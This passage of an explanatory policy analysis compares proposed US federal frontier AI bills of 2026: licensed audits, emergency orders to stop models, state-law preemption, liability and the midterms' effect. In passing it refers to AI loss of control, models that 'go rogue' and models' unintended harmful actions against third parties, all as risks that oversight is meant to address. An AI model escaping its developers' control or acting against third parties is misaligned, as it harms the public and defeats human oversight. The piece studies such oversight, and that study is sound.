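A company reaches the top tier when its revenue averages about $1.7 billion a year and its spending averages about $3.3 billion. The laboratory with no revenue would now have the basic duties, as it does in California, but not the heavier ones, however much it spent.

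Several of the bill's definitions fix problems in the state laws. A developer would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. This would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which California's law missed, though the bill does not define "loss of control". Catastrophic risk would also include help with a cyber weapon, so an attack that used a model to black out a city could count even if a hacker directed the model step by step.

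The sponsors also adopted a form of Andreessen Horowitz's marginal-risk test. Their version excludes a risk if it comes from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model. Because the comparison leaves out other AI models, the exclusion would not have helped Anthropic, which defended Fable by pointing out that rival models could find the same software flaws.

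The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but never lower it. This seems backwards, because the bill also requires officials to consider advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold.

The preemption was much narrower than in June. States could not impose new duties on frontier developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. They would keep their general laws, their rules on the use of AI and their protections for minors, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. State attorneys general could also request the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. The summary leaves unclear whether the preemption would cover existing laws, because it refers to "new" obligations but lists as its target the three frontier laws that states had already passed.

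### How a licensed audit would work

The bill has two kinds of audit. A compliance auditor asks whether a large developer follows its own framework, much as Illinois will require. An independent verification organization has the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. The process would run as follows:

1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary writes rules on auditors' qualifications, funding and conflicts of interest.
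2. An organization applies for a license with a plan that covers its tests, its staff, how it will prescribe fixes and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary grants the license only after finding that the organization is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate.
3. Each very large developer hires a licensed auditor within a year of the first license going to an organization with room for clients.
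4. The developer gives the auditor access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It may impose reasonable security measures, but the auditor has to report any significant limits on its work.
5. At least every six months, the auditor sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for a softer version first.
6. The developer has 14 days to tell the auditor what it will fix. The auditor has another seven to say whether that is enough. By day 30, the Under Secretary receives the developer's full response, and the public gets a redacted report.
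7. If new evidence undermines an earlier finding, the auditor reports it within seven days. If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. An auditor loses its license if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This gives auditors a reason to be strict that auditors in Illinois don't have. However, the developer still chooses its auditor, which was the main problem in the Gujarat pollution audits.

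If the government used its full 180 days and issued a license on the last day, a developer could wait another year before hiring anyone. That would be about 18 months after the bill became law.

The standard that auditors would apply is also easy to meet. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Take the earlier example of a model with a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm, which a $200 million precaution would remove. If the model brings society $20 billion in benefits a year, the developer could meet the standard without the precaution, because the benefits far exceed the expected harm of $500 million. Society would still be better off with the precaution, which costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Under a better standard, auditors would ask whether each further safeguard was worth its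 cost.

A developer could probably reject an auditor's advice without being fined, though bad publicity and the threat of an emergency order would give it some reason to listen. The penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply to such things as failing to hire an auditor, refusing it access or misleading the government. A company that had no auditor for a year could owe $365 million.

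The auditors would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Without some protection, most organizations might refuse work that could bankrupt them. But with so little liability, keeping auditors careful would depend almost entirely on license rules.

### Stopping a model

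The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, even if no auditor had reported one. A provisional order would last 45 days, while a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Violations could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic's leaked October draft instead required the government to persuade a judge first. The FRONTIER Act's sequence would be much safer if tests showed that a model could help someone black out a city.

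The bill would also limit the executive branch. No federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe except through an emergency order, and the Secretary would have to give written reasons. The administration's letter about Fable, by contrast, contained no specific details. A future administration could still claim to be acting on other grounds, but bypassing the emergency-order process would be harder to defend in court.

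### A better reception, mostly from safety groups

*What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, compiled praise from across the policy world. Bullock, who had thought the June draft would do more harm than good, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Samuel Hammond of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation liked that the bill concentrated oversight on a handful of companies. Policy Gradients, the foundation's policy publication, also welcomed the narrower preemption.

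Even supporters wanted changes. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. With an 18-month start, a state's rules could disappear long before a licensed auditor visited anyone, which is a serious problem. ARI was less enthusiastic in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

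No investor or frontier developer appears in Trahan's collection. The stated positions of investors and developers suggest they would disagree over the details. David Sacks said in September that he could accept audits by truly independent auditors, and the licensing rules aim to ensure that independence. Andreessen Horowitz would welcome federal control of development but had offered only a short list of "model facts" in exchange. OpenAI's June blueprint accepted audits and incident reports but gave the government's evaluator no veto, so the emergency orders go further than the blueprint did.

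### Trahan drops the preemption

Trahan's November 2026 revision would not override stronger state laws. Like the July bill, it would use independent verification organizations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte is not a sponsor, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

Dropping the ceiling answered the safety groups' main objection, but a Republican who joined the original deal to get one national standard would have little reason to support the new one. California could pass Senator Becker's limits on self-improving AI, for example, and developers would have to follow them on top of the federal rules.

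Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of December's three frontier bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The bill leaves auditors to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, so the quality of the auditors matters more than anything else in it.

### The Senate's version of the trade

Senators worked on their own proposals in September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that members of both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

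The most closely watched talks were between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their September draft reportedly imposed a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models and preempted state laws. It was a larger trade than Obernolte and Trahan's. A duty of care had been the central requirement of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and it would apply even to a developer that faithfully followed a poor framework.

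*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the two senators were far from a deal as of October 9. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their preferred bill between the election and the start of the new Congress. But Republican views had also shifted. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee that handles most technology bills, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

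### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, released the MONITOR Act around the start of December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would evaluate the models. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. A statute could at least specify what developers had to prove.

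Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest of these bills to what Sacks calls an "FDA for AI". The objections to licensing, that approval can be slow and that officials can misuse it, apply to the bill in full. A delay at the agency would keep even a safe model off the market, whereas the July FRONTIER Act lets a developer release a model unless the government finds a reason to stop it.

Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published a draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week. The three had outlined a frontier AI law on November 19, so the draft is very likely that proposal in legal text. It was the only one of December's three frontier bills with sponsors from both parties.

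Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing before internal use would address cases like the Medicare break-in.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Victims of break-ins like those of 2026 could then sue without proving intent. The rule would do less to prevent a $500 billion catastrophe, because a developer cannot pay damages that exceed its assets.

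CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how many resources they use to build them, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Limits on resources would be easier to check than limits on capabilities, but they would miss some progress. For example, if CAISI let a developer triple its training compute each year and better algorithms also doubled what each operation achieved, effective compute would grow sixfold a year.

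These powers come close to what Dario Amodei asked for in November. But most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, though emergency orders would be available almost immediately. Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive within a year or two, so the main safeguards might arrive after the models they are meant to cover.

| | Scope | Duties before release | Power to block | Liability | State laws | Sponsors and status |
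| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Great American AI Act** | Frontier developers, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, model reports | None | General law continues | Overrides laws "specifically regulating" development for three years | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others; June draft |
| **FRONTIER Act, July** | Above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Model report; safety framework for larger developers | Emergency orders | General law continues; auditors mostly immune | Overrides state rules on three frontier subjects | The same six members; introduced |
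| **FRONTIER Act, revised** | Advanced models | Evaluation, without binding federal standards | Yes | No new rule reported | Leaves stronger laws in force | Trahan (D); November |
| **Senate draft** | Frontier developers | Duty of care | Yes | Depends on how courts could enforce the duty | Overrides state laws | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D); no deal by October |
| **MONITOR Act** | Advanced models | Evaluation and approval | Yes, by refusing approval | No new rule reported | Leaves stronger laws in force | Schiff (D); introduced |
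| **SAFE AI Act** | Frontier models | Government testing against federal standards | Yes | Developers liable for models' unintended actions | Leaves stronger laws in force | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R); December draft |

### What the midterms change

Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January. Bills that have not become law by then expire with the old Congress, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new majority will decide which ones get hearings and votes.

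The result also weakens the case for trading away state laws. While Republicans controlled the House, Trahan needed someone like Obernolte to get a bill moving. Starting in January, Democrats can do three things without the president's approval: pass a bill in the House with their own votes, if they agree among themselves; block any attempt to preempt state laws that offers nothing in return; and subpoena incident records from developers.

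The president can veto a bill, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. If Democrats held 54 Senate seats, for example, they would need six Republicans to reach a final vote and 13 to override a veto. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act therefore counts for more than one House vote, because it makes it easier for other Republicans to support the bill.

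Democrats could attach frontier rules to a bill that Trump wants, such as the annual defense bill. Republicans tried to pass preemption the same way in 2025 and failed. Both parties also have a reason to settle the issue before the next presidential election. Hashim and colleagues list essays in which the Republican Nathaniel Moran argues that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards, and Trahan argues that Democrats cannot wait until 2028.

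Trump has reasons both to accept and to oppose a frontier AI law. His administration already decides informally when some models may be released, so he may not object to a law that confirms this power. But a law would make officials meet deadlines, give written reasons and answer to judges. The July FRONTIER Act would have removed much of the discretion that officials used against Fable, and if Trump wants to keep that discretion, he might veto the bill for that reason alone.

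Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses auditors. The Secretary "may" stop a dangerous model but would not have to, even if an auditor warned that it could black out a city. Howard Lutnick, who was Secretary in 2026, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns, according to Bullock.
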